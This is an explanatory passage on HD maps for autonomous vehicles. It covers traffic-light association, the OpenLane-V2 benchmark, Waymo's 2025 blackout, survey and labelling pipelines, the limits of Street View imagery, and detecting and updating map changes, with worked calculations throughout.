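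The software also has to tell neighbouring lights apart. If two lights are 60 pixels apart and the software matches each light it detects to the nearest expected position, it picks the right one as long as the shift is less than 30 pixels. The 27-pixel shift is just under that limit. A heading error of one degree causes a shift of more than 30 pixels even if the position is perfect, and the car could then read the left-turn arrow as the light for going straight.

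In general, the match is safe if

e + d · θ < s / 2

where e is the sideways position error, s is now the gap between the lights, and θ is in radians. The focal length cancels out, so a sharper camera doesn't solve the problem. With a position error of half a metre and lights 3 metres apart, a car with a heading error of half a degree can tell them apart from 115 metres away. At one degree, the distance falls to 57 metres, not much more than the 48 metres needed for a gentle stop from 50 km/h. The error budget that Reid and colleagues drew up for local roads allows half a degree, which would be just enough here.

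When a car's camera detects two traffic lights side by side, matching both to the map at once is safer than matching each separately. An error in the car's estimated heading shifts their expected positions in the image by the same amount, so the left light is still on the left. This method fails if a truck hides one of them.

Pitch can cause a similar mistake where two junctions follow each other on a straight road. Suppose one light is 100 metres away, another is 80 metres beyond it, and both hang 4 metres above the camera. The near light should appear 80 pixels above the horizon and the far one 44. If braking tips the car's nose down by one degree, both lights move up the image by 35 pixels. The far light then appears at 79 pixels, almost exactly where the software searches for the near one, which has moved out of the search window. To avoid reading the wrong junction's light, the software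 has to correct for pitch or detect that the lamp looks too small to be the near one.

### Recording which lanes a light governs

Chen and colleagues class the association between a traffic light and a lane as a "logical" element of an HD map, while the light itself is a physical object. Lidar can measure a light's position but not which traffic it controls, so a person or software has to work that out from the layout of the junction.

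Lanelet2 links lights to lanes through a rule, or "regulatory element". The rule lists the lights and the stop line, and each lane it governs contains a reference to it. At the crossroads described earlier, with a left-turn lane and a right lane for everything else, light A shows a left arrow, and lights B and C are ordinary round signals.

| Entry in the map | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 (traffic light) | Light A, stop line S |
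| Rule 2 (traffic light) | Lights B and C, stop line S |
| Left lane | Its two edges, rule 1 |
| Right lane | Its two edges, rule 2 |

A car in the left lane looks up rule 1, searches the image for light A and stops at line S if the arrow is red. If a mapmaker swapped the two rules, the car could turn left across oncoming traffic on a green light meant for vehicles going straight.

Recording this is harder when one lane allows several movements. Suppose the city adds a right-turn arrow, light D. A car in the right lane has to obey B and C to go straight and D to turn right, so one rule for the whole lane isn't enough. The map can attach a rule to each strip through the junction, since Lanelet2 treats those strips as lanes too.

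A traffic light's position may not show which lanes it governs. A light may hang over a lane next to the one it governs or stand on the far corner of a skewed junction, so the light nearest to a car's path may be for other traffic. Where a side road runs beside a main road to the same cross street, drivers on the main road may see both sets of lights. Some lights have louvres that hide the lamps from neighbouring lanes, so a working light can look broken from those lanes.

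A car may also need more than the right light to determine what it is allowed to do. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a junction with a green light and a no-right-turn sign. The light permits the car to go, but the sign and the lane graph together show that it may only go straight.

### Inferring the association without a map

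A car without a prepared record has to infer from its cameras which lights govern which lanes. Researchers usually test this on OpenLane-V2, a public benchmark that adds labels to recordings from Argoverse 2 and nuScenes, with 1,000 scenes from each at two frames per second. The labels include the centreline of each lane and a box around each light or sign in the front camera's image. Each box is labelled with one of four light states or nine types of sign. A table of zeros and ones links these to the lanes, with a one in row i and column j if light or sign j governs lane i.

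*Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark gives a model credit for linking a lane to a traffic light only if the model has found both. The predicted lane must follow the true one closely along its whole length, and the benchmark averages the results for distance limits of 1, 2 and 3 metres. For the light, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes must be more than a quarter of the total area they cover.

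For each lane, the benchmark then ranks the lights and signs that the model links to it with more than 50% confidence, and calculates an average precision:

AP = (1/n) · Σ P(k) · r(k)

Here n is the number of lights and signs that govern the lane, P(k) is the share of the first k guesses that are right, and r(k) is 1 if guess k is right and 0 if not. Suppose two lights govern a lane, and only the first and third of the model's three guesses are right. The lane scores (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the model makes only one guess and it is right, the lane scores 0.5, and if the model fails to find the lane, it scores 0. A lane that no light or sign governs scores 1 if the model links nothing to it.

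The benchmark repeats the calculation for each light and sign, ranking the lanes linked to it. The average of all these values is TOP_lt, which researchers usually multiply by 100.

The table shows results on the Argoverse 2 half, as Kim and colleagues list them. The detection scores are also average precisions.

| Model | Year | Lanes found | Lights and signs found | Links between them (TOP_lt) |
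|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoNet | 2023 | 28.6 | 48.6 | 23.9 |
| TopoPoint | 2025 | 30.3 | 54.9 | 29.3 |
| TopoCurve | 2026 | 33.9 | 55.6 | 33.0 |
| TopoHR | 2026 | 36.1 | 48.3 | 34.6 |
| TopoReach | 2026 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 36.9 |

TopoReach is Kim and colleagues' own model, published in November 2026. The nuScenes half appears to be harder. *TopoCurve* (Deaconu and Diosan, 2026) reports a TOP_lt on that half of 29.4 for its own model and 27.1 for TopoPoint.

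Missed lanes and missed lights also lower the score, so 36.9 does not mean that the model links 37% of lights correctly. Using a relabelled version of the benchmark, Kim and colleagues separated the effect of missed lanes from that of wrong connections between lanes. If TopoReach had perfectly connected the lanes it found across junctions, it would have scored 52.9. It scored 46.3, so most of the lost points came from lanes it had missed. The same may be true of links to lights.

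The benchmark is also stricter than real driving in one respect. TopoCurve, for instance, works from single frames, whereas a car approaching a junction has the same light in view for several seconds and can combine evidence from many frames.

The scores may be too generous in other respects. *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* (2025) cites earlier findings that training and test locations overlap substantially in datasets of this kind, so a model may have seen some of the test junctions before. The lane labels also extend only 50 metres ahead, about the distance a car needs to stop gently from 50 km/h, so a high score would not show that a model can identify the right light early enough.

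The labels are inconsistent. In the Argoverse 2 half, 90% of the linked lights are linked only to lanes outside the junction, while in the nuScenes half, 61% are linked only to lanes inside it. Kim and colleagues' version links each light to the lanes that face it as they enter the junction, because a driver has to obey the light before crossing the stop line. It doesn't separate the links by turn, so it can't test cases where the right lane has its own turn arrow.

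On that version, Kim and colleagues raised the score for links from 33.1 to 37.3 by grouping lanes that enter from the same side and letting the model use the whole group to judge each lane. An HD map already contains this grouping in its lane graph. The scores have risen by more than half since 2023, but even allowing for the strict scoring, they are far too low for a driverless car to rely on inferred links alone.

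### When the signal is dark

A traffic light that has lost power is hard to see at night. A car that detects only lit lamps could drive through the junction as if there were no signal. If the map records the light, the software can tell that one should be there and stop the car.

Even when the map shows a traffic light, a car that detects no lit lamp can't determine why. The power may have failed, a truck or low sun may be hiding the lamps, or the city may have removed the light since the map was made. If the power has failed, the car should stop and take turns with other traffic, but if a truck is hiding a green light, stopping could cause a rear-end collision.

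On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and they take turns. Waymo's account does not mention maps, but having the signals' positions on a map probably helped the cars recognize so many unlit ones.

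The cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm what to do, a precaution that dated from Waymo's early deployment. This had worked in smaller outages, but on 20 December so many requests came at once that they formed a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Chinmay Jain of Waymo told the city's supervisors that the cars coped at first but had more difficulty as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

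A small shortage of staff is enough to cause long delays. Suppose cars send ten requests a minute and the staff can answer eight. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. A car that stands in a junction for that long also obstructs other cars.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over. Its account does not give the number of cars that had stalled. Local News Matters' *SF supervisors grill Waymo over December blackout* gives over 1,500 in its text but only "hundreds" in its headline. In January, Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, according to the local transportation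 authority, SFCTA.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), rather than a failure of the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since the cars could evidently handle dark signals in most cases. But the software's design also contributed, because it let thousands of cars depend on a limited number of people at once.

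Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information that neither the map nor their sensors had supplied. At a hearing in March, Jain said the company could now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars would not need to ask for help at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). After such a notice, a power failure is by far the most likely reason for an unlit signal. The notice doesn't help when a single light fails on its own. When police direct traffic by hand, as they did at some junctions that night, the car still has to interpret an officer's gestures to know who goes first.

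## Collecting the data, and why old street-level imagery is not enough

To make an HD map, a company first has to record the streets. In 2019 Waymo was doing this in Los Angeles with three minivans, each with a person at the wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is mapping L.A. in hopes of someday introducing driverless taxis*. Waymo still starts this way in a new city. In August, Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that the company would begin mapping streets there within weeks and run tests with specialist drivers. In October, Vorano's *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (2026) reported similar plans for Canada.

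Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo, has published street photographs in Street View since 2007. Mapping a new city would be much easier if those photographs could replace the survey drives.

### Survey drives and alignment

*THMA* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese company Tencent makes HD maps. The four steps are collecting data, processing it automatically, making and checking the map, and releasing it. A satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, record the survey car's route, while lidar and cameras record the street. Tencent mounts the lidar at the back of the car, tilted at 45 degrees, to get a dense scan of the road surface.

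One pass is rarely enough, because other vehicles block the view. If parked cars hide any given stretch of kerb 40% of the time, one pass would miss 40% of the kerb. Three passes would miss only about 6%, provided that different cars are parked there each time. Three passes in one hour would help much less, because many of the same cars would still be there.

The software then has to combine the passes into one 3D model. A pole scanned on two passes should appear once, but satellite errors differ from pass to pass, so at first it appears twice. A common solution is to treat every position of the survey car as unknown and find the positions that minimize

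E = Σ (x_i − g_i)² / σ_g² + Σ (x_i − x_j − m_ij)² / σ_m²

Here x_i is the car's position at moment i and g_i is the satellite reading at that moment. The offset between two positions, m_ij, comes from the inertial unit or from matching two lidar scans of the same place. Each σ is a measurement's typical error, so more accurate measurements get more weight.

Suppose the car drives exactly the same line twice, but the satellite readings put the two passes 60 cm apart. If the satellite error is typically 50 cm and the lidar match is good to 5 cm, the solution moves each pass about 30 cm towards the other and leaves them 3 mm apart. The kerb now appears as a single line. But averaging two satellite readings only reduces a typical error of 50 cm to about 35 cm, so the whole street may still be that far from its true position on the Earth. Alignment therefore improves relative accuracy much more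 than absolute accuracy.

### Labelling

At this stage the model is only a cloud of points, with no record of which points belong to a lane line or a traffic light. Tencent's software first removes vehicles and projects the points near the ground onto overhead images. Each image covers about 51 metres square, in pixels 5 cm across. Each pixel records the strength of the laser reflection, which shows paint, and the heights of the highest and lowest points within it. If those two heights differ by 12 cm, the pixel probably contains a kerb.

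One model then finds traffic lights, signs, poles, kerbs and barriers in the 3D points. Another identifies 20 types of lane marking in the overhead images, and a third identifies their colour from photographs. Labels with high confidence go straight into the map. People check and correct the rest, and their corrections help to retrain the models.

Lasers cannot measure some map entries, such as local driving rules. Waymo says it works with local officials and traffic engineers to learn each city's rules.

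According to Tang and colleagues, the system labels more than 90% of Tencent's HD map data automatically and makes labelling over ten times faster. At its peak, over 1,000 people used it to produce more than 30,000 km of map data in a day, or about 30 km per person. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a smaller gain in *VMA* from another system, which splits a large scene into pieces, labels each one and joins the results. It reduced human labour by 52.3% and took an average of 160 minutes to label a scene hundreds of metres across.

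The amount of checking could explain much of the difference. If models label a share a of the items, and checking a label takes a fraction c of the time needed to draw it by hand, the work left for people is

(1 − a) + a · c

With a = 0.9 and no checking, a tenth of the work remains, as at Tencent. If people check every label and each check takes 40% as long as drawing the label, 46% remains, close to the result for *VMA*.

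Skipping the checks is risky because a model can give a wrong label with high confidence. Suppose a kilometre of city street has 100 entries, the models label 90 of them with high confidence, and 0.5% of those labels are wrong. The map would then contain about one unnoticed error every two kilometres. People make mistakes too. In one of Tencent's examples, a person labelled only the visible part of a pole among trees, while the model also correctly marked the hidden part.

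Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a large model that produces HD maps from combined camera, lidar and radar data. Its final stage, the "World Decoder", produces the maps, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo does not say how accurate the maps are, or whether they are added to the prior map or used only during the trip. The model has evidently not replaced the survey, since Waymo was still planning to map new cities in 2026.

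### Checking and release

Software can test the map before release against rules that any valid road network should satisfy. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that includes such tests and needs no survey car. It starts from open government data for the German state of Lower Saxony, which give each road's centreline, width, number of lanes and direction of travel. The software divides the road into lanes, connects them at junctions by position and heading, and adds heights from an aerial laser survey with one-metre resolution.

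It then checks the result. In 45 maps from four cities, every point on a lane edge had a height, every edge had at least two distinct points, and no lane led into itself. In another 13 maps, no lane turned more tightly than the 10-metre radius in German design guidelines for urban roads. He and colleagues also added 30 faults to a correct map: ten missing heights, ten lanes that were too narrow and ten that led into themselves. The checks found all 30 and raised no false alarms.

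This is a useful way to catch software faults, but the rules only test whether the map is consistent with itself. If the government data recorded one lane where the road has two, the workflow would draw a single wide lane, and the map would still satisfy the rules that He and colleagues applied to their real maps. The checks would also miss a swap between the rules for the left-turn arrow and the round lights at the crossroads described earlier, because checks on signals are left for future work. The workflow doesn't aim for centimetre accuracy either, since it can't be more precise than its sources. It could provide a first draft for a survey to correct, and similar checks could run on maps made with lidar.

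Once a map passes its checks, the company converts it into the format the cars use and releases it. Waymo tests each new map before sharing it with the rest of its fleet.

### Collecting data from ordinary cars

A company can also collect data from its customers' cars. Mobileye (2026), which makes driver assistance systems, announced in July that its crowd-sourced data covered more than 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe. The data came from over 8 million vehicles, which drove 34 billion miles in the previous year. Even if those miles were spread over ten million miles of road, each mile would get an average of 3,400 passes, though motorways get far more than quiet lanes.

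Averaging many passes can make up for less accurate sensors. If one pass places a lane line to within a metre and the errors are independent, the average of 100 passes is accurate to within 10 cm. But errors that recur on every pass don't average out. Tall buildings, for example, may reflect satellite signals in much the same way each time.

Mobileye's figures show that ordinary cars can revisit roads far more often than a survey fleet could. But the figures describe coverage, and the announcement concerns driver assistance, so they don't show that 95% of roads are mapped with the stop lines, lane graph and signal associations that a driverless car needs.

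### What street photographs leave out

Street View is the largest archive of street photographs. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Street View for Whom?*, put it at over 220 billion images from more than 100 countries. Its first defect as a source for HD maps is the content of the images, which would be a problem even if they were all new.

Street-level imagery shows the road from widely spaced viewpoints. If the panoramas are 10 metres apart, a lidar that scans ten times a second on a car at 50 km/h makes about seven full scans for each panorama, one every 1.4 metres. If a van hides a stop line in one panorama, the next may be taken from beyond the line, with another vehicle in the way.

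Street-level imagery also gives poor depth information. *Using Deep Learning to Identify Utility Poles with Crossarms* compares Street View to a sensor that gives the direction of an object but not its distance. Software can triangulate from several panoramas, but only if it knows where each camera was and which way it pointed. A one-degree error in the camera's heading shifts the line of sight to a kerb 20 metres away by 35 cm, which exceeds the usual 10 to 20 cm tolerance for an HD map, and any error in the camera's position adds to that. Aligning overlapping photographs can reduce these errors, but it works poorly where neighbouring images share few clear features.

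The camera also misses much of the roadside. *Measuring Neighborhood Walkable Environments* reports that most Street View images are taken from the middle of the road and miss details such as kerb ramps, and parked vehicles make the pavement harder to assess. *Coverage and Bias of Street View Imagery in Mapping the Urban Environment* (2024) found that the images showed only 62.4% of buildings in the study area and, on average, 12.4% of each building's facade. More of the lane lines should be visible because they are closer to the camera, but the study shows that images of a street can still miss things on it.

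Photographs are least reliable for working out which lanes a traffic light controls. At the crossroads with the left-turn lane, a panorama might show all three lights and the arrows painted on the road. A person could reasonably guess that the leftmost light controls the left lane, but if the green arrow was unlit when the camera passed, the image may not show that it exists. A survey car waiting at the stop line can record a full signal cycle, including which queue moves when each light turns green.

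### How old the images are

The second defect is age. Google says images take months to process and may be a few months to a few years old. *Designing a User-centric Framework for Information Quality Ranking* (2024) says Street View typically revisits a location about once a year. If that were true everywhere, the average image would be about six months old.

Measured image ages are much higher. In *Assessing Google Street View Image Availability in Latin American Cities* (2020), Fry, Mooney and colleagues sampled points across 371 cities in April 2019 and looked up the date of the newest image near each. In the median city, the average age was 61.4 months, or just over five years. The city averages ranged from 9 months in San Miguel, El Salvador, to almost 10 years in Matamoros, Mexico.

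| Country or region | Sampled points with an image | Average age | Standard deviation of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 36% | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Brazil | 48% | 4.9 years | 2.7 years |
| Central America | 8% | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |
| Chile | 40% | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Colombia | 46% | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Mexico | 52% | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Peru | 47% | 5.0 years | 0.9 years |

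Central America had the newest images but very few of them. Across all the cities, only 45% of the sampled points had any imagery, even though every point was within 100 metres of a road. Google may have photographed many of these places again since 2019.

In *Google Street View in 2026* (2026), Mark Litwintschik analysed an online dataset of about 7.2 million points across much of the world, with the date of the latest Street View image at each. About 69% of the dates were from 2016 or earlier, and only 13% were from 2023 or later. Every point counts equally, however much traffic it gets, so remote roads may make the images look older than they are where people usually drive. The dataset also lacks several countries.

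The type of neighbourhood is a poor guide to the age of its images. In Latin America, better-off districts tended to have newer images. Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Seattle and Chicago, where wealthier areas tended to have older images, while the links in Detroit were mostly weak. Even in Seattle, the correlation between home values and image age was only 0.34, which explains about 12% of the variation. A mapping company would therefore have to check the date of each image.

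Image dates can also change within a single junction. Curtis, Curtis and colleagues (2013) studied the dates of Street View images in *Using google street view for systematic observation of the built environment*. They found that the date often changed without warning, mostly at intersections, according to *Assessing the environmental characteristics of cycling routes to school*. This is a serious problem for a lane graph, because software could connect a lane photographed in 2016 to one added in 2022.

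The cycling study compared Street View images of Belgium from 2009 with visits in the winter of 2013. Agreement was poor on the type of cycle lane and on traffic calming, both of which affect how a car should drive. The researchers suggested the four-year gap as one possible reason.

Dashcam and crowd-sourced photographs can be much newer, but they show only the places where people happened to drive. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord, 2025) compared two archives, Street View and the crowd-sourced Mapillary, with the road networks of 28 cities. Mapillary's images of Dakar came almost entirely from the west of the city. Street View covered all of Los Angeles, but had photographed some neighbourhoods much more often than others.

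### How many roads change in three years

Old images would do little harm if roads never changed. The rates of change that Lambert and Hays measured make it possible to estimate the harm. If p is the share of their 30-metre squares, or tiles, that change in five months, and the rate stays constant, the share that has changed at least once after t months is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/5)

For Pittsburgh, p is 0.0068. Three years is 7.2 periods of five months, so the chance that a tile has changed in that time is P = 1 − 0.9932^7.2, or about 4.8%. A 5 km trip crosses about 167 tiles, and on average about 8 of them would differ from a three-year-old image. In Palo Alto, the average would be 0.8.

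| City | Tiles changed in 5 months, per 1,000 | Tiles changed in 3 years | Changed tiles on a 5 km trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 4.8% | 8.0 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 4.0% | 6.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 3.3% | 5.4 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 2.7% | 4.5 |
| Austin | 0.9 | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.8 |

At Pittsburgh's rate, five-year-old images would be out of date on about 13 tiles of the trip, and ten-year-old images on about 25.

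The data cover only five months, so the constant rate is an assumption. A city may have had unusually many roadworks in those months. If crews keep returning to the same streets, fewer separate tiles will change over three years than the formula predicts.

The rates also come from surface streets that Argo AI's cars visited often, so they don't apply to motorways and may be too high for quiet residential roads. When Lambert and Hays included every tile visited at least once, the Pittsburgh rate fell from 6.8 to 5.2 per 1,000. They treat the lower figure as a lower bound, because a car that passes only once or twice can easily miss a change.

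The figures count only changes to lane geometry and crosswalks, so they are too low for a full HD map, which would also have to reflect new speed limits, turn restrictions and traffic lights. But many of the changed tiles would cause little trouble, for example where a white line has become yellow.

Changed tiles also tend to come in groups, because a change to the lanes often extends for tens or hundreds of metres. If each change covers four tiles, the eight on the Pittsburgh trip amount to about two separate changes. Some trips would then meet none, with a probability of roughly

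e^(−2) ≈ 14%

By the same reasoning, about 80% of trips in Palo Alto would meet none. A company could therefore test old images on a few routes there, find no problems and wrongly conclude that the images were good enough for every city.

Argo AI's experience shows the value of keeping a map up to date. Across its cities, its cars found about one changed tile in every 18,124 they entered, or roughly one every 540 km. With a three-year-old map of Pittsburgh, a car would cross a changed tile about every 600 metres. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers several cities, but that can't explain such a large gap.

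A new survey also starts to go out of date. At the Pittsburgh rate, about 0.2 tiles on the 5 km trip would change in the first month. But a company that does its own surveys can choose when to drive a street again, instead of waiting for someone else to update an archive.

### What old photographs are good for

Old photographs can still provide a first inventory of a city. Many objects stay in place for years, and a planner often needs to know only that they exist. *Using Deep Learning to Identify Utility Poles with Crossarms* estimated the locations of poles from 37,160 Street View images. Similar software could list the junctions that probably have traffic lights, count lanes on main roads and identify complicated places that need extra survey passes.

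Studies of neighbourhoods support this use. Fry and colleagues note that Street View audits generally agree well with in-person visits, although small objects are hard to identify. Fred Hutch's *From sidewalks to graffiti* (2025) describes a comparison of old and new images, typically taken 10.5 years apart, of 2,118 places in four US metropolitan areas. Trained auditors recorded twenty features, including crosswalks and pavement quality. Seventeen of these were the same in more than 90% of the places.

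That is accurate enough for planning a survey, but not for driving. An auditor who records that a crosswalk is present in both images would not notice that it had moved by two metres, along with the stop line in front of it. The survey team can use an inventory to decide where to look for such details, but still has to measure them on the street.

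## Finding changes in the road and updating the map

Suppose a city repaints one approach to the crossroads with the left-turn lane. The crew moves the stop line and the crosswalk three metres back from the junction, and changes the arrow in the left lane so traffic there may also go straight. Every driverless car in the area now has a stale map, one that no longer matches the road.

The city may tell the mapping company about roadworks at a junction. If it doesn't, one of the company's cars has to detect that the road no longer matches the map, get through the junction safely and report the change. The company then has to confirm the report, edit the map, check the edit and send it to the fleet.

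### Noticing the mismatch

The first step is map change detection, which means deciding from sensor data that the map does not match the road. One method compares two estimates of the car's position. Pannen and colleagues (2019), whose work Lambert and Hays summarize, ran two particle filters at the same time. A particle filter tracks many guesses about where the car is and favours those that fit the measurements. The first filter used satellite positioning and odometry, a record of the car's own movement. The second combined odometry with camera detections of lane lines and road edges, which it matched to the map.

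If the map is right, the two sets of guesses should overlap. If a crew has moved the lanes two metres to the left, the second filter places the car two metres too far to the right, while the first still gives roughly the true position. The size of the disagreement, in standard deviations, is

d / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where d is the distance between the two estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. With a satellite error of 1 metre and a camera error of 0.1 metres, a two-metre shift amounts to about 2 standard deviations, which chance alone produces about 5% of the time. A 30 cm shift would be lost in the noise. Pannen and colleagues gave a group of simple classifiers both sets of guesses, along with the differences between expected and actual measurements. Even so, a method based on lane lines and road edges would probably miss the repainted junction, because the stop line moved backwards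 and the lanes did not move sideways.

An outdated map can also cause errors in the localization needed to compare the map with sensor data, as Hasberg, Stiller and colleagues (2021) warn in *Boosted Classifiers on 1D Signals*. Their method needs only a very rough position. It aligns separate groups of map features with the sensor data, then checks the groups against one another. If the poles and kerbs fit the map after the same small shift but the lane markings need a different one, the markings have probably changed.

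Lambert and Hays trained a neural network to compare the map with the camera image directly. Their software draws the map as it should look from the front camera, and combines the drawing with the photograph and a set of labels for road, lane markings and crosswalks. The network classifies the scene as changed or unchanged. Lidar helps the software leave out map features hidden by vehicles, since a crosswalk behind a truck would otherwise look like one the city had removed.

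Real changes were too rare to train on, so Lambert and Hays made training examples by editing correct maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk, adding a cycle lane or changing a dashed line to a solid one. They kept the recordings of real changes for testing. To find these changes, reviewers searched more than nine months of Argo AI's fleet records in three rounds, to identify, confirm and describe each one. The resulting dataset has 1,043 recordings, 54 seconds long on average, of which just over 200 contain a real change.

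The table gives the average of a network's accuracy on changed scenes and its accuracy on unchanged ones, so guessing scores 50%. It covers changes visible to the front camera within 20 metres.

| What the network received | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 84% | 54% |
| Map and photograph | 86% | 68% |
| Map, photograph and labels | 84% | 72% |
| The same, with the map or labels sometimes withheld in training | 84% | 73% |

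The first row shows how misleading artificial tests can be. A network given the map but no view of the road scored 84% on the artificial test, because it had learned to recognize edited maps from signs such as lopsided lane markings. On real changes it did little better than guessing.

The best network detected 72% of the changes and raised a false alarm in 26% of the unchanged scenes. The network itself ran in about 2 milliseconds, so accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed. Lambert and Hays concluded that such a model was still far from ready for use on a car. They also assumed that the car knew its exact position, an assumption that Hasberg and colleagues wanted to avoid.

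### How many changes a fleet meets

About 5.5 of every 100,000 of the 30-metre tiles that Argo AI's cars entered had changed, or about one every 340 miles of driving. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet about 12,000 changed tiles a week. There would be far fewer separate changes, because one repainted junction can cover several tiles and many cars may pass it before the company corrects the map.

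The rate comes from city streets in 2020 and 2021, and another fleet's rate would depend on its roads and how quickly it updates its maps. Lambert and Hays applied the same rate to all driving in the United States and got about 9.5 billion encounters a year. They call this an upper bound because it assumes motorways change as often as city streets.

There would be far more false alarms. The same fleet would enter about 215 million tiles a week. If its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, that would be about 2.1 million false alarms, or nearly 180 for every changed tile. At the 26% rate of Lambert and Hays' best network, there would be about 56 million. To keep false alarms from outnumbering changed tiles, the detector could wrongly flag only about one tile in 18,000.

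### Driving on with a doubtful map

When a car detects a possible change in the road, it can keep using the rest of the map. *Automatic Verification of High Precision Maps for Highly Automated Driving*, a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposes marking the changed part as invalid for the rest of the car's software. At the repainted junction, the car could stop using the mapped stop line and arrow but still use the kerbs and traffic light positions.

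*Lane Accurate Detection of Map Changes based on Low Cost Smartphone Data* (Jomrich, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) mentions two responses to a detected map change, slowing down and handing control to a person. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it has to slow down and rely on its sensors, take another route, ask a remote worker or stop. Each of these has a drawback if the alarm is false. Needless braking annoys passengers and may surprise the driver behind, and a needless stop can block a junction.

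The right response depends on the probability p that the road has changed, and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of acting when nothing has changed and C_miss is the cost of carrying on when something has. If missing a change is a thousand times as costly as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down as soon as p exceeds about 0.1%. Editing the map for the whole fleet needs much stronger evidence. If a wrong edit does as much harm as a missed change, the threshold is 50%.

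One alarm from Lambert and Hays' best network would not raise the probability of a change to even the lower threshold. Before the alarm, the odds that a tile has changed are about 1 to 18,000. The network is 2.8 times as likely (0.72 / 0.26) to raise an alarm at a changed tile as at an unchanged one, so an alarm raises the probability only to about 0.015%. Suppose a better detector caught 95% of changes and wrongly flagged 1% of unchanged tiles. That ratio of 95 would raise the probability to about 0.5%, enough to justify slowing down. But the car would also slow down for a false alarm about every 3 km, which may be too often for a taxi service.

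### From a report to a corrected map

More cars can supply the missing evidence. With the better detector, a second alarm at the same place raises the probability to about 33%, and a third to about 98%. Three cars might pass a busy junction within minutes, but the same evidence could take weeks to gather on a quiet street, so a company might send a car to check.

This calculation assumes that the cars' errors are independent, and they often aren't. A faint old line that shows through new tarmac could fool every car with the same software, so ten alarms might be little better than one. Reports from different times of day, directions or sensors are better evidence.

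Some systems combine the reports for each stretch of road. A later design from Pannen and colleagues (2020) divides the map into short links and updates the probability of change for each link whenever a car passes. When the probability crosses a threshold, the system triggers an update for that link. Ordinary phones can also contribute. Jomrich and colleagues' method uses satellite positions collected from many road users to find a hazard and mark its extent. This could reveal a closed lane, but phone positions are too coarse to show that a stop line has moved three metres.

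The company also has to decide whether the change is permanent. If it edits the map while the crew is still at work, it may record a temporary layout and have to edit the map again a few days later. If it waits, more cars will drive through with the old map. A sensible compromise is to send a warning at once, such as an instruction to ignore the mapped stop line or avoid that approach, and correct the geometry later.

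KIT's project describes two ways to correct the map permanently. The company can survey the place again or update the map directly from data that passing cars have sent. A new survey takes longer than direct updating but gives better measurements. With direct updating, the cars may have seen only part of the change. At the crossroads, their cameras could easily record the new stop line while a queue of traffic hid the new arrow. The corrected map would then have the stop line in the right place but still forbid a movement that the city now allows.

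An editor therefore has to check every map entry the change could affect, including those that no car reported. The new arrow adds a connection to the lane graph from the left lane to the far side of the junction. It also changes which traffic lights apply to that lane, because cars can now go straight from it and need a light for that movement. Automatic checks can catch a broken connection, but a person may have to look at photographs to confirm which movements the lights control.

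The last step is to send the correction to the cars. *Dynamic Map Update Protocol for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles* describes a protocol that reduces the data by sending each vehicle only what is relevant to it. Levinson and Thrun's localization map takes 10 megabytes per mile. At that rate, a city with 2,000 miles of road would take 20 gigabytes, while 120 metres of road around one junction would take less than one megabyte. The stop line, lane graph and signal rules should arrive together, because a car with only part of the update could have a map that matches neither the old junction nor the new one.

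The share of stale tiles is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time the company takes to correct each one, so halving the correction time helps as much as halving the rate of change. In Pittsburgh, about 0.0045% of tiles changed per day. If each correction took a week, a car would meet a stale tile about every 96 km. If it took a day, the car would meet one about every 670 km.

### Using an old map to draw a new one

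A model on the car could shorten this cycle by comparing the old map with the sensor data and drawing a new one as the car drives. Nuro, a US developer of driverless vehicles, tested this idea on several years of real changes (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*).

The model used cameras and lidar to draw lane centres, lane dividers, road boundaries and driveways in a 90-metre square around the vehicle. The team trained it on more than 13,700 scenes from Houston and Mountain View, using simulated old maps made by altering correct ones. Some alterations deleted or duplicated lines, or gave them the wrong type. Others moved individual points, shifted whole lines, warped the map or simulated an error in the car's position. This was meant to teach the model to check the map against its sensor data rather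 than simply copy it.

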